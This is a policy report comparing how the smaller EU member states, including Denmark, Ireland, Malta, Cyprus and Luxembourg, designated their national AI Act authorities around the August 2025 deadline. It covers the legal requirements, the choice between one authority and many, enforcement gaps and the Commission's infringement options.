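# How smaller EU member states met or missed the August 2025 deadline to name their AI Act authorities

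## What each state had to do by 2 August 2025

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages and are stricter where the risk is higher. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction for the public, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sifts job applications or scores people for credit, must meet detailed requirements. Systems at the third level have lighter transparency duties, and all other systems have few duties or none.

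National authorities supervise AI systems, the products and services that people use. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath many applications. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a hybrid model of enforcement and reports researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven across the EU because national enforcement dominates.

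Each member state had to name its national AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025. Many were late. In June 2026, the website artificialintelligenceact.eu still rated the designations as clear in only nine of the 27 states.

In this report, the smaller member states are the 13 with fewer than about seven million inhabitants. Eurostat gives their populations on 1 January 2025, in millions, as Bulgaria 6.4, Denmark 6.0, Finland 5.6, Ireland 5.4, Slovakia 5.4, Croatia 3.9, Lithuania 2.9, Slovenia 2.1, Latvia 1.9, Estonia 1.4, Cyprus 1.0, Luxembourg 0.7 and Malta 0.6. Together they have about 43 million people, just under a tenth of the Union. The AI Act has no such category, and the cut-off was chosen for this comparison. It falls in a wide gap, as the next state up, Austria, has 9.2 million people. Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026) puts growth across the whole Union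 over the following year at 706,000, which is too small to matter here.

### The authorities and the contact point

"National competent authority" is the Act's umbrella term for two kinds of body, and each state needs at least one of each.

A market surveillance authority oversees AI systems already on the market. It takes complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, and it can demand documents and data, order corrections and impose penalties. Its basic powers come from a 2019 EU regulation on surveillance of ordinary products, which the AI Act extends to AI systems.

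A notifying authority works at an earlier stage. Specialised outside organisations must assess certain high-risk systems before they are sold. The notifying authority vets these organisations, reports the ones it accepts to the Commission and the other states, and monitors them afterwards, but does not test any AI itself. An organisation that has passed this procedure is called a "notified body". A state's report to Brussels about which authorities it has designated is also called a notification, but it is a separate procedure.

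The single point of contact is the market surveillance authority that deals with the Commission, other member states and the public on behalf of the country's other AI Act authorities.

Separately, each state had to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, by 2 November 2024. All 27 have done so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but being identified in this way does not make a body a national competent authority.

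### Article 70 and the duty to report penalties

Article 70 of the AI Act sets out the main duties. Its first paragraph, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, requires each state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A state may set up new bodies or use existing ones, and it may give all the work to one body or divide it among several, a choice with large consequences for a small administration. Whatever the structure, the authorities must act independently, impartially and without bias.

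Paragraph 2 requires each state to tell the Commission who its authorities are, what each one does, and about any later changes. The state must also choose a single point of contact and notify the Commission of its choice. It must publish electronic contact details for the authorities so that companies and citizens can reach them.

The AI Act's paragraph on naming authorities gives the date of 2 August 2025 only for publishing their contact details. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, counted 88 national responsibilities in the law. His *The AI Act* (2024) lists designation as a task with no date of its own, and takes 2 August 2025 from Article 113, under which the whole chapter on governance began to apply that day. The Commission has treated the date as a deadline for designation. In *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025), a notice of 1 August 2025,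 it wrote that states had to "designate and empower" their authorities by the next day. Empowering them matters because an authority without legal powers cannot investigate or fine anybody.

The European Commission then publishes the contact points on its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, where an asterisk marks a state whose national decision still awaits final adoption. It also warns there that it may open an infringement procedure, its legal action for breaches of EU law, against a state that fails to designate a market surveillance authority in time.

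Paragraph 3 is about means. States must give the authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, and infrastructure. The authorities need enough permanently available staff who between them understand:

- AI technologies, data and data computing
- personal data protection and cybersecurity
- fundamental rights
- health and safety risks
- existing standards and legal requirements

The AI Act sets no minimum headcount for the authorities and does not lower its requirements for smaller states. Malta, with 574,000 people, needs the same range of expertise as Germany, with 83.6 million. States must review these requirements every year.

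The next two paragraphs require the authorities to maintain adequate cybersecurity and keep what they learn confidential. Under paragraph 6, each state must report to the Commission by 2 August 2025, and every two years after that, on its authorities' money and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative per state, for discussion and possible recommendations. The remaining paragraphs cover exchanges of experience, advice to smaller companies, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions.

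Article 99 also requires states to set penalties for breaches of the Act, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, and to notify the Commission of these rules. Zenner gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for this too, so a state could name its authorities on time and still miss part of what was due that day.

### Where a state could not choose freely

Article 70 lets each state choose its authorities. Article 74 limits that choice in three fields, according to the consolidated version of the European Commission's *Article 74*.

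Some products, such as medical devices, already have their own EU safety law. By default, the authority that supervises such a product also supervises any high-risk AI in it. A state may choose another relevant authority "in appropriate circumstances", provided it ensures coordination with the sector's regulators.

The financial supervisor is the default authority when a bank or insurer uses high-risk AI in direct connection with its financial services. A state may choose another authority if the circumstances justify it and the authorities coordinate.

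The rule is stricter for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes. For these, the state must choose its data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions. EU law on police data sets out those conditions, which include independence. A government that wants a single AI regulator must either ensure that the regulator meets them or bring in the data protection authority for this part of the work.

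Article 74 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. But states could not easily put off these choices until then, because the Commission asked about them a year earlier.

### The Commission's reminder and its checklist

Roberto Viola, the director-general who heads the Commission's digital department, signed a letter about all this on 25 June 2025, a little over five weeks before the deadline. His staff emailed it the next morning to the permanent representations of all 27 states in Brussels, under the subject line "Courtesy reminder about upcoming obligations under the AI Act". The letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), is polite and short. Its annex is more useful, because in it the Commission spelled out what it expected to receive. Rearranged as a checklist, a complete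 notification contains:

1. Every national competent authority, with the scope of its powers under the Act.
2. The single point of contact, and the place where the public can find the contact details.
3. A justification for any departure from the default authorities for regulated products or finance, with the arrangements for coordination.
4. The legal conditions showing that the authority for law enforcement, borders and justice is the data protection authority or meets the same conditions.
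5. The national legal provisions that give the market surveillance authorities their powers.
6. For the notifying authority, whether a national accreditation body does the assessment and monitoring, how the authority avoids conflicts of interest, how it keeps the people who assess an organisation apart from those who decide on it, and what competent staff it has.
7. The name and reference of the legal act that designates the authorities, with a link if there is one.
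8. The report on money and staff, including the state's view of whether they are adequate.
9. The name and reference of the law on penalties.

Viola's department also planned for states that would not be ready. A state whose designating act was still a draft on 2 August had to list the steps taken and those remaining, with their timing, and give an expected adoption date. It also had to report any legislative, administrative or political circumstances that might change that date. The European Commission asked for much the same information about an unfinished penalties law.

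A government could thus answer the letter on time with only a bill and a timetable. That kept the Commission informed but gave no authority legal powers and left the duty to designate unmet. Items 5 and 7 are the first things to check when judging whether a designation is complete, because a press release or an entry on the Commission's list can name an authority when neither is in place.

### What the authorities enforce, and from when

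In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It kept the August 2025 deadline in Article 70 but postponed much of what the new authorities are supposed to enforce.

| Date | What starts to apply or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities, notified bodies and penalties; duties for general-purpose models |
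| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; most of the remaining rules, including Article 74 |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox per state, a supervised setting for testing new AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, previously due in August 2026 |
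| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, previously due in August 2027 |

A market surveillance authority that was in place on time had little besides the eight prohibitions to enforce in its first year, so a short delay was less serious in practice. This applies less to notifying authorities, whose work has to come early because organisations need approval before they can assess AI systems.

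The delays also had consequences beyond the states responsible for them. In the recitals, which explain the amending regulation, EU legislators cited the late establishment of national authorities and the late arrival of technical standards as reasons for moving the high-risk dates. They did not say how much weight each reason carried.

The Omnibus also moved some supervision from the states to the EU's AI Office, which now has exclusive charge of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine as defined in EU law. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

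Within the first group, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The AI Office's exclusive role covers the companies that supply the systems, but generally not their customers. The AI Office therefore supervises a developer that builds a chatbot on its own model, while Latvia supervises a Latvian employer's use of that chatbot and a recruitment tool that a Latvian firm builds on somebody else's model.

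National authorities still have a role in cases that have passed to the AI Office. The AI Office can ask them to carry out inspections on its behalf. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach by a company the AI Office supervises, it can send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. A state that has not named a contact point cannot trigger this four-month deadline.

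## Choosing between one authority and many

The smaller member states' approaches range from a single AI Act authority to more than a dozen. The centralised model gives one body all or most of the national enforcement tasks. In the distributed model, existing regulators enforce the Act in their own fields, such as finance, transport or medicines, and one body coordinates them.

The table below runs roughly from the most concentrated designs to the most divided. Most of it comes from a tracker last updated on 17 June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind artificialintelligenceact.eu. The counts for Luxembourg and Finland come from *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* by Parisini and Dervishaj (2025), the latter based on a 2024 proposal. Ireland's count comes from *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* by Lynch and Davis (2026),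 a briefing from the Irish parliament's research service. Ireland's contact point has changed since June.

| State | Market surveillance | Single point of contact | Notifying authority | Status, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications, possibly with the data protection commissioner | Commissioner of Communications | Commissioner of Communications | Designated |
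| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Communications Regulatory Authority | Innovation Agency | Designated |
| Malta | Malta Digital Innovation Authority (lead); data protection commissioner | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Malta Digital Innovation Authority; an early plan added the National Accreditation Board | Designated |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government (lead); Data Protection Authority; Court Administration | Agency for Digital Government | Agency for Digital Government | Designated |
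| Slovakia | Office for Digital Integrity (lead); Office for Personal Data Protection; Ministry of Justice | Office for Digital Integrity | Office for Standardisation, Metrology and Testing | Draft law |
| Slovenia | Agency for Communication Networks and Services, with other bodies | Agency for Communication Networks and Services | Five, including three ministries | Designated |
| Luxembourg | Eight, led by the National Commission for Data Protection | National Commission for Data Protection | Three | Draft law |
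| Finland | 11 existing bodies in the proposal | Transport and Communications Agency | Four | Designated |
| Latvia | 12 to 14 | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Suggestion in a ministry's report |
| Ireland | 14 existing bodies | AI Office of Ireland; until July 2026, the enterprise minister | Four | Designated |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia | None | None | None | No authority |

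Population does not explain the choice. Luxembourg, the second-smallest of the 13, plans eight market surveillance authorities, while Lithuania, with about four times as many people, has one.

Cyprus comes closest to a purely centralised model, but sources disagree on whether it has one authority or two. The Future of Life Institute lists only the Commissioner of Communications. Parisini and Dervishaj, who also corresponded with officials, add the Commissioner for Personal Data Protection as a market surveillance authority within its existing field. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) also counts Cyprus among the states that gave their data protection authority this role. Two is more plausible, because a data protection authority or its equivalent must oversee AI in policing and border control. Pinto found that Lithuania had left out its data protection authority as of July 2025, so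 another Lithuanian body has to qualify as the equivalent.

Sources differ on how many market surveillance authorities Ireland has. The government refers to 15 competent authorities, and the Future of Life Institute describes all 15 as market surveillance authorities. Lynch and Davis list nine in the designation regulations of July 2025 and five more that the government agreed to add, for a total of 14. The fifteenth body, the Minister for Transport, is only a notifying authority.

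Little is public about the plans of the last three states, Bulgaria, Croatia and Estonia. Pinto reported in 2025 that all three were drafting laws. A minor Bulgarian party wrote a draft and put it out for consultation but did not submit it to parliament, so it is weak evidence of what the government wants. Bulgaria's Ministry of Electronic Governance coordinates the country's work. Croatia sent its Central State Office for the Development of Digital Society to a meeting of the European AI Board in September 2024, and Estonia sent its Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. Attending the Board does not give either body power to enforce the Act.

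### The case for each model

The Irish government chose the distributed model in March 2025 to use its sectoral regulators' existing knowledge. A railway regulator, for example, already knows which railway failures are dangerous and is familiar to railway companies. Pinto also points to the experience of existing regulators. He adds that a new body may lose time organising itself, although it can build its whole structure around the AI Act.

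Parisini and Dervishaj suggest that speed also mattered, since a state could hardly build a new institution by August 2025. They infer this from official documents, and the point supports using existing bodies, whether one or many. Cyprus and Lithuania also relied on existing regulators and kept the number very low. Dividing the work between bodies can cause delay. Pinto attributes part of the lateness across the EU to arguments over which body should get which powers, and gives France as an example.

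The best argument for a single authority in a small country is the shortage of specialists. Private employers can often pay them more, as Parisini and Dervishaj point out. A country that can recruit ten specialists gets a working team if they sit in one office, but if it spreads them over 14 regulators, some will have none.

Ireland divided the powers among several authorities and gave the new AI Office of Ireland the task of helping the others get technical, legal and regulatory expertise. Lynch and Davis think this function may be meant to satisfy the Act's staffing requirement. The arrangement could work for occasional difficult cases, but it is less convincing as a substitute for the permanent staff that Article 70 requires.

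Coordination is the other weakness of the distributed model. Two regulators may read the same rule differently, or each may assume the other is handling a case. Parisini and Dervishaj describe Finland's design as accepting slower procedure in return for deeper knowledge of each field. Luxembourg's bill addresses the coordination problem by making its data protection commission both the default authority and the coordinator. Ireland's law provides for a co-operation forum and agreements between regulators.

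There is less evidence on cost. A single authority avoids duplicating specialists and equipment, while existing regulators already have offices, lawyers and inspectors. Lynch and Davis found no public regulatory impact analysis of the Irish bill, which would normally compare the two approaches. In an earlier assessment of the effect on small companies, the government said only that the national law would not add to their obligations under the AI Act.

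### Two complaints in Cyprus and Ireland

Suppose two people complain in late 2028, one about a recruitment tool and the other about AI in a medical device. The duties for both kinds of system will apply by then. Neither system is built on its maker's own general-purpose model, so national authorities are in charge.

The first person is a job applicant who suspects that an employer's screening software rejects older candidates. In Cyprus, the applicant writes to the Commissioner of Communications. The right office is easy to identify, but its background is in telecommunications and post, so it may need outside help to judge discrimination in hiring. The data protection commissioner could also have a role if the complaint concerns the use of personal data. Parisini and Dervishaj noted in 2025 that Cyprus had no implementing law to settle how the two commissioners would coordinate or how penalties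 would work.

In Ireland, the same applicant faces a list of 14 bodies. The most likely is the Workplace Relations Commission, which already deals with employment disputes, though the Data Protection Commission might also take an interest. Under the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, which the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament) passed that July, an authority's officer can serve a notice of suspected non-compliance. The case can then go to an independent adjudicator, whose decision takes effect once the High Court confirms it.

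The new law gives its powers only to authorities designated under the original regulations, which left out five bodies, including the Workplace Relations Commission. The Commission can use these powers only if the promised amendment is in force.

The second complaint comes from a patient who believes AI software in a medical scanner missed a tumour. In Ireland this goes to the Health Products Regulatory Authority, which already regulates medical devices and is also a notifying authority under the AI Act. The Health Service Executive, which runs public hospitals, is also on the list of authorities, so the patient might still write to the wrong one.

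It is less clear where the patient should complain in Cyprus. The lists name the Commissioner of Communications, but under the AI Act's default rule, the existing regulator of a product also supervises the high-risk AI in it. Unless Cyprus has chosen otherwise, the complaint belongs with its medical device regulator. Pinto counted such regulators only when national law named them. A state counted as having one authority may therefore have one for most uses of AI and several more for regulated products.

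### Why the comparative studies disagree

Three studies have classified the national designs, but their classifications conflict, partly because of timing and partly because they use different definitions of "centralised".

Parisini and Dervishaj examined bills, government decisions and official statements from eight member states that had taken formal steps or announced a plan by April 2025. Five of them are smaller states: Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta. The paper classes a system as "centralised" if it is under direct government control, "unified" if it has a single independent authority, and "fragmented" if several authorities divide the responsibilities. Italy counts as centralised because both of its agencies answer to the government. Lithuania also has two authorities, but one is independent, so it counts as fragmented, as does Luxembourg, which has eight. The paper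 describes Cyprus as centralised but leaves it out of the final grouping.

The authors acknowledge that they worked partly from translations and studied formal plans rather than how the authorities perform. One passage on Luxembourg appears to confuse the national data protection commission with the commissioner who oversees data protection inside the government.

Pinto mostly counted authorities, which makes the results easier to compare. The study covers the 14 designs that were public on 23 July 2025, nine of them from smaller states. Seven of the 14 had three market surveillance authorities or fewer, and the other seven had five to 13. Nine of the 14 had a single notifying authority. Pinto relied on public documents and machine translation, and included the unofficial Bulgarian draft and an unofficial German one. Some of the counts are out of date. For example, Slovenia had four notifying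 authorities in the study but has five in its final law.

The newest and broadest survey is a database from the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the database listed 72 bodies from 30 jurisdictions, the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Official documents directly support 60 of the 72 entries. The database classes 67% of the jurisdictions as federated, its term for distributed, and 26.7% as centralised. The other 6.6% are undefined.

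These percentages are based on imprecise labels. Cabas Arráiz names the eight of 30 jurisdictions that make up the 26.7%: Spain, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta. Yet eleven weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no designated authority in Estonia, Austria or Belgium. Estonia may have chosen one in the meantime, but Cabas Arráiz cites no such decision. The label may only describe the design the researchers expect.

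Luxembourg fits poorly in the centralised group because it plans to have eight market surveillance authorities. Cyprus and Croatia are not in that group, and the two undefined jurisdictions are Bulgaria and Iceland, so both must be in the federated group, although Croatia had no authority in June.

The database also cannot contain every sectoral regulator, because it lists 41 market surveillance authorities for all 30 jurisdictions, while Ireland, Finland and France alone have or have planned about 40. Its broad finding is still believable, because ten of the 14 designs in Pinto's figures had more than one market surveillance authority. For any single state, the national law is a better guide than the database's label.

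### Independence and the Irish minister

How many authorities a state has is a separate question from how close they are to the government. Article 70's independence requirement concerns how authorities act and does not expressly exclude ministries. Ministries are notifying authorities in Finland and Slovenia, and Slovakia's draft would make its Ministry of Justice a market surveillance authority.

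The European Data Protection Board, whose members are the EU's data protection authorities, recommended in July 2024 that states use these authorities to supervise high-risk AI and serve as contact points, citing their independence and experience. Nine of the 14 states in Pinto's study gave them a market surveillance role, but only Luxembourg also made its data protection authority the contact point. One objection, set out in a German draft law, is that these authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and might hold back innovation. Parisini and Dervishaj see a similar tension in government-run designs, which may allow faster decisions but raise doubts about impartiality.

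The question is sharpest in Ireland, where 2025 regulations made the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment the single point of contact, a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The minister is a politician whose department also exists to help businesses grow. The department said that having the contact point inside it would streamline coordination between Irish regulators, the European Commission and others. The arrangement was also meant to be temporary. Pinto notes that a junior minister had told parliament that a new central authority would take over. These practical reasons do not address the objection about independence.

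In September 2025 the government promised a National AI Office by 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *SI No 404 of 2026* (2026) set the Office's first day as 31 July 2026, two days before the promised date. IoD Ireland's *AI Round Up EU and Irish Developments* reports that the new law also came into operation on 31 July. Section 42 makes the Office the contact point in place of the minister, who keeps the other two roles.

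The Office is legally independent, but the minister can order it to follow government policy on AI, a power that the law firm William Fry describes as a qualification of its independence. Such an order cannot apply to the rules on fines or to the Office's work in coordinating regulators, sharing information between them or finding them expertise, but it can apply to the Office's other main job, promoting AI innovation.

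The minister also appoints the board. Later members must come from a list recommended by the state's recruitment service, but the first ones did not have to. According to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026), the chair is Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, and the seven members include a serving enterprise department official. The others come from universities, business and accountancy. Paul Byrne, the chief executive, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors.

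The government's February 2026 outline of the bill would have made the Office a market surveillance authority as well as the contact point, according to RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The bill published in June dropped the market surveillance role and left all investigation to the sectoral regulators, a change that TechCentral.ie (2026) flagged as a potential conflict with Article 70. Parliament then passed the bill without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), so the potential conflict remains.

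The conflict arises because the contact point has to be a market surveillance authority, and under the new law the Office, unlike the minister before it, is not one. The change moves the role further from politics, but Ireland's arrangement now fits the wording of the AI Act less well. The government might solve this by adding the Office to the list in the 2025 regulations, though it would then have to give the Office some enforcement work of its own.

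## Passing the law and notifying the Commission: who was on time

After choosing a model, each government still had to write it into a legal act and notify the European Commission. A week before the deadline, Pinto found that most member states were behind schedule. The table shows how far the 13 smaller states have got, based mostly on the Future of Life Institute's tracker of 17 June 2026. The last column gives each state's entry on the Commission's list of contact points as of 15 April 2026.

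| State | National act | Date | Authorities, June 2026 | Commission's list, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Law 467 | Signed 14 May 2025, in force 2 August 2025 | Both kinds, for part of the Act | Blank |
| Ireland | Statutory Instrument 366 of 2025 | 25 July 2025 | Both kinds | Listed |
| Malta | Not named in the tracker | Market surveillance decided by 1 April 2025 | Both kinds | Blank |
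| Cyprus | Not named in the tracker | On the Commission's list by September 2025 | Both kinds | Listed |
| Lithuania | Not named in the tracker | On the Commission's list by September 2025 | Both kinds | Listed |
| Slovenia | National law | In force November 2025 | Both kinds | Listed with asterisk |
| Finland | Law 1377/2025 | In force 1 January 2026 | Both kinds | Blank |
| Luxembourg | Bill | Introduced December 2024 | Proposed | Listed with asterisk |
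| Slovakia | Draft law | No date in the tracker | Proposed | Blank |
| Latvia | Ministry report only | No date in the tracker | Suggested | Listed |
| Bulgaria | None | – | None | Blank |
| Croatia | None | – | None | Blank |
| Estonia | None | – | None | Blank |

### Who met the deadline

Denmark and Ireland have the clearest claim to having met the deadline, because each has a dated legal act that names both kinds of authority. The Danish law took effect on the day of the deadline, and the Irish regulations came eight days earlier.

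Malta very probably met the deadline too. In an answer dated 1 April 2025 and published by the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025), a Danish ministry wrote that, as far as it knew, Malta was the only member state with a final decision on its market surveillance authorities. This does not establish when Malta named its notifying authority.

It is less clear whether Cyprus and Lithuania met the deadline. The Future of Life Institute lists both kinds of authority for each country but gives no legal act or date. Both countries had a contact point on the Commission's list by mid-September 2025, about six weeks after the deadline, so they were either on time or not very late.

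Slovenia's law took effect about three months late and Finland's five months late.

Ireland was on time but not fully ready to enforce the AI Act, although its government announced in September 2025 that it was among the few countries that were (Euronews, 2025). The July 2025 regulations left out five of the planned market surveillance authorities, and the law on investigations and fines did not follow until July 2026.

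### The six unfinished states

Luxembourg's government introduced a bill in December 2024, two months before Denmark's, but the bill was still a draft 18 months later. The Danish bill went from introduction to signature in 11 weeks. Scope may explain some of the difference, since Luxembourg's bill covers the whole AI Act, while Denmark's first law dealt with a small part of it.

Slovakia also had a draft law in June 2026. Latvia had only the report from its Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development, and Bulgaria, Croatia and Estonia had appointed no authorities.

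The tracker records where each state stood but not why it was late. Pinto's general explanation, that ministries and regulators argue over who gets which powers, could explain the delays in Latvia and Luxembourg, where many bodies would share the work. It fits Estonia and Croatia less well because neither had published a plan for ministries and regulators to dispute.

Any of the six could have made progress since June, as Germany did. On 17 June its bill still had to pass both chambers of parliament, and by 29 July it was in force, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

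### The Commission's list

The Commission published the first contact points in 2025, before it published any list of authorities. Euronews reported in September that these covered Spain and six smaller states: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Slovenia.

By March 2026 the list had eight states, according to Marcelin's note for the European Parliament. The April version also has eight, and the new one is Italy. The list therefore gained no smaller state in seven months, although Finland's law took effect during that time.

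For five of the 13 smaller states, the April entry does not match the national record. The entries for Denmark, Finland and Malta were blank, although all three had designated authorities. Slovenia's entry still had the asterisk for a decision awaiting final adoption, five months after its law took effect. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre was listed without an asterisk, which implied a final decision, but two months later the Future of Life Institute knew only of a ministry's suggestion. Either Latvia made a decision that the institute missed, or the Commission left out an asterisk.

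One reason for the blanks is that designation and notification are separate steps. On the same page, the Commission wrote that it was still considering the notifications, so a blank could mean that a state had not reported its contact point or that the Commission had not finished checking the report. Cabas Arráiz also found authorities in national law that were missing from the Commission's websites, and attributed this to administrative lag. That explanation is reasonable for Finland, whose law was three and a half months old in April, but less convincing for Denmark after eight months or Malta after a year.

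The list also covers only contact points, so a state can appear on it without having a notifying authority, as Spain did in June 2026. In his letter, Viola had asked governments for the full set of authorities, which is a much better test.

A blank entry is weak evidence of anything, but it is a practical problem because a regulator in another country who needs a Danish counterpart would look there first.

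### Smaller states against larger ones

The tracker gives a better comparison than the Commission's list, because it covers notifying authorities as well. Sorting its 27 entries by population gives this result for June 2026:

| | Both kinds of authority | Partly settled | No authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller states | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Larger states | 2 | 9 | 3 | 14 |

"Partly settled" means a state had a pending bill, had announced its choice, or had appointed only one of the two kinds of authority. Among the larger states, only Hungary and Italy had finished.

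More than half of the smaller states had finished, compared with one in seven of the larger ones. Three states in each group had nothing in place. Of the states that had started, most of the smaller ones had finished, while most of the larger ones were still working on a bill.

With only 27 states, chance could produce some of this gap. If size made no difference and the nine finished states were a random draw, seven or more of them would be smaller states just under 4% of the time. Adding Germany alone as a tenth finished state raises that figure to about 9%. The pattern is suggestive, but one new German law weakens it noticeably. The exact population cut-off matters less. Moving Austria, the next state up, into the smaller group would make the count seven of 14 smaller states against two of 13 larger ones.

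The type of legal act may matter as much as a country's size, so the count does not show that being small was the cause. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary a government decree, neither of which has to go through the full parliamentary process. Germany and Poland each needed a bill to pass two chambers, and Poland's lower house passed its bill in June 2026.

The count is for June 2026, not the deadline, and it includes Slovenia and Finland, which were late. On 2 August 2025, between two and five of the 13 smaller states had both kinds of authority in place, depending on whether Malta, Cyprus and Lithuania are counted. Italy's law took effect only that October. The Future of Life Institute calls it the first national law in the EU to implement the AI Act, but the Institute's tracker dates Denmark's to August, so the tracker's finer details need checking.

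The count's largest weakness is that it treats a designation as a yes-or-no matter. Denmark counts as a yes.

### Denmark's partial designation

Denmark planned to legislate in two steps. Caroline Stage Olsen, then digital minister, introduced the first bill on 26 February 2025. In the accompanying written statement, *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, Stage Olsen (2025) said the bill was meant to provide a framework for supervising prohibited AI systems.

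The resulting law is short. Besides naming the notifying authority and the contact point, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025) divides market surveillance by prohibition:

- The Agency for Digital Government supervises five of them, including the bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- The Data Protection Authority supervises two, on predicting crime by profiling people and on sorting people by sensitive traits from their biometric data.
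- The Court Administration supervises the courts' own use of prohibited AI, except where they act as courts.

Within that field, the Danish authorities can demand information, enter business premises without a court order and examine an AI system on the spot. They can also order a company to comply or temporarily ban a system that may pose a risk. A breach of the prohibitions carries a fine. Denmark was ahead of Ireland on enforcement powers in August 2025.

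Denmark's law covers seven of the AI Act's eight original prohibitions. The eighth restricts live facial recognition by police and, according to the Act's recitals, does not bind Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU justice policy. The Danish law lists the prohibitions by letter, so it also does not cover the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images, unless parliament has since amended the law.

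Denmark deliberately made no market surveillance authority responsible for enforcing the transparency duties or the high-risk rules. In *Orientering om høring over udkast til lovforslag*, a letter to parliament on 16 September, the same minister (Stage, 2025) explained that Law 467 covered only the parts of the AI Act that had applied from February and August 2025, and that a second law would replace it and cover the whole Act.

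The timetable for that second law was tight. Consultation ran until 8 October 2025, and the government's legislative programme, which Folketinget published, scheduled the bill for the second half of February 2026. The law was meant to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the consultation reply from Danske Regioner (2025), the association of Danish regions. The transparency duties would begin the same day.

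The government introduced the bill, but it lapsed when Denmark held a general election in March 2026. The transparency duties began on schedule without a Danish supervisor. In B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report of 6 August, the responsible ministry said it was still working on designating the authorities and expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the parliamentary year opening in October.

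Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry objected that companies cannot postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority to guide them.

The EU's AI Office fills only part of the gap, because it does not generally supervise the people and businesses that use AI tools. A Danish firm that publishes a deepfake must label it, but no Danish authority can enforce that rule. The lack of a supervisor for high-risk AI is less urgent, because the first high-risk duties now start in December 2027.

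Work under the first law has continued. In September 2026 the Agency for Digital Government announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had completed its first inspections. The same month it opened a consultation on another AI bill, which is easy to confuse with the one that lapsed. *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) concerns public bodies' use of personal data in AI systems, and its title does not mention supervision under the AI Act.

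Denmark had a published law, a contact point and penalties by the deadline, so it would have passed most of the checks in Viola's annex. It fails the check on scope, which requires an authority with power over each part of the AI Act that already applies. A country's result on this check can change from one year to the next even if its national law stays the same.

### What the Commission can do about a late state

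The European Commission's remedy is the infringement procedure, and its *July infringements package* (2026) shows the order of the steps. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, and the state has two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it may send a reasoned opinion, which usually gives the state another two months. After that, it may take the state to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The state can end the case at any stage by fixing the problem.

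The Commission's pace of enforcement varies a great deal. Spain had to submit a report on nature conservation by 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act deadline. The Commission sent Spain a letter in January 2026 and a reasoned opinion in July. Slovakia received a letter about its plastics rules in May 2025, and the next step came 14 months later.

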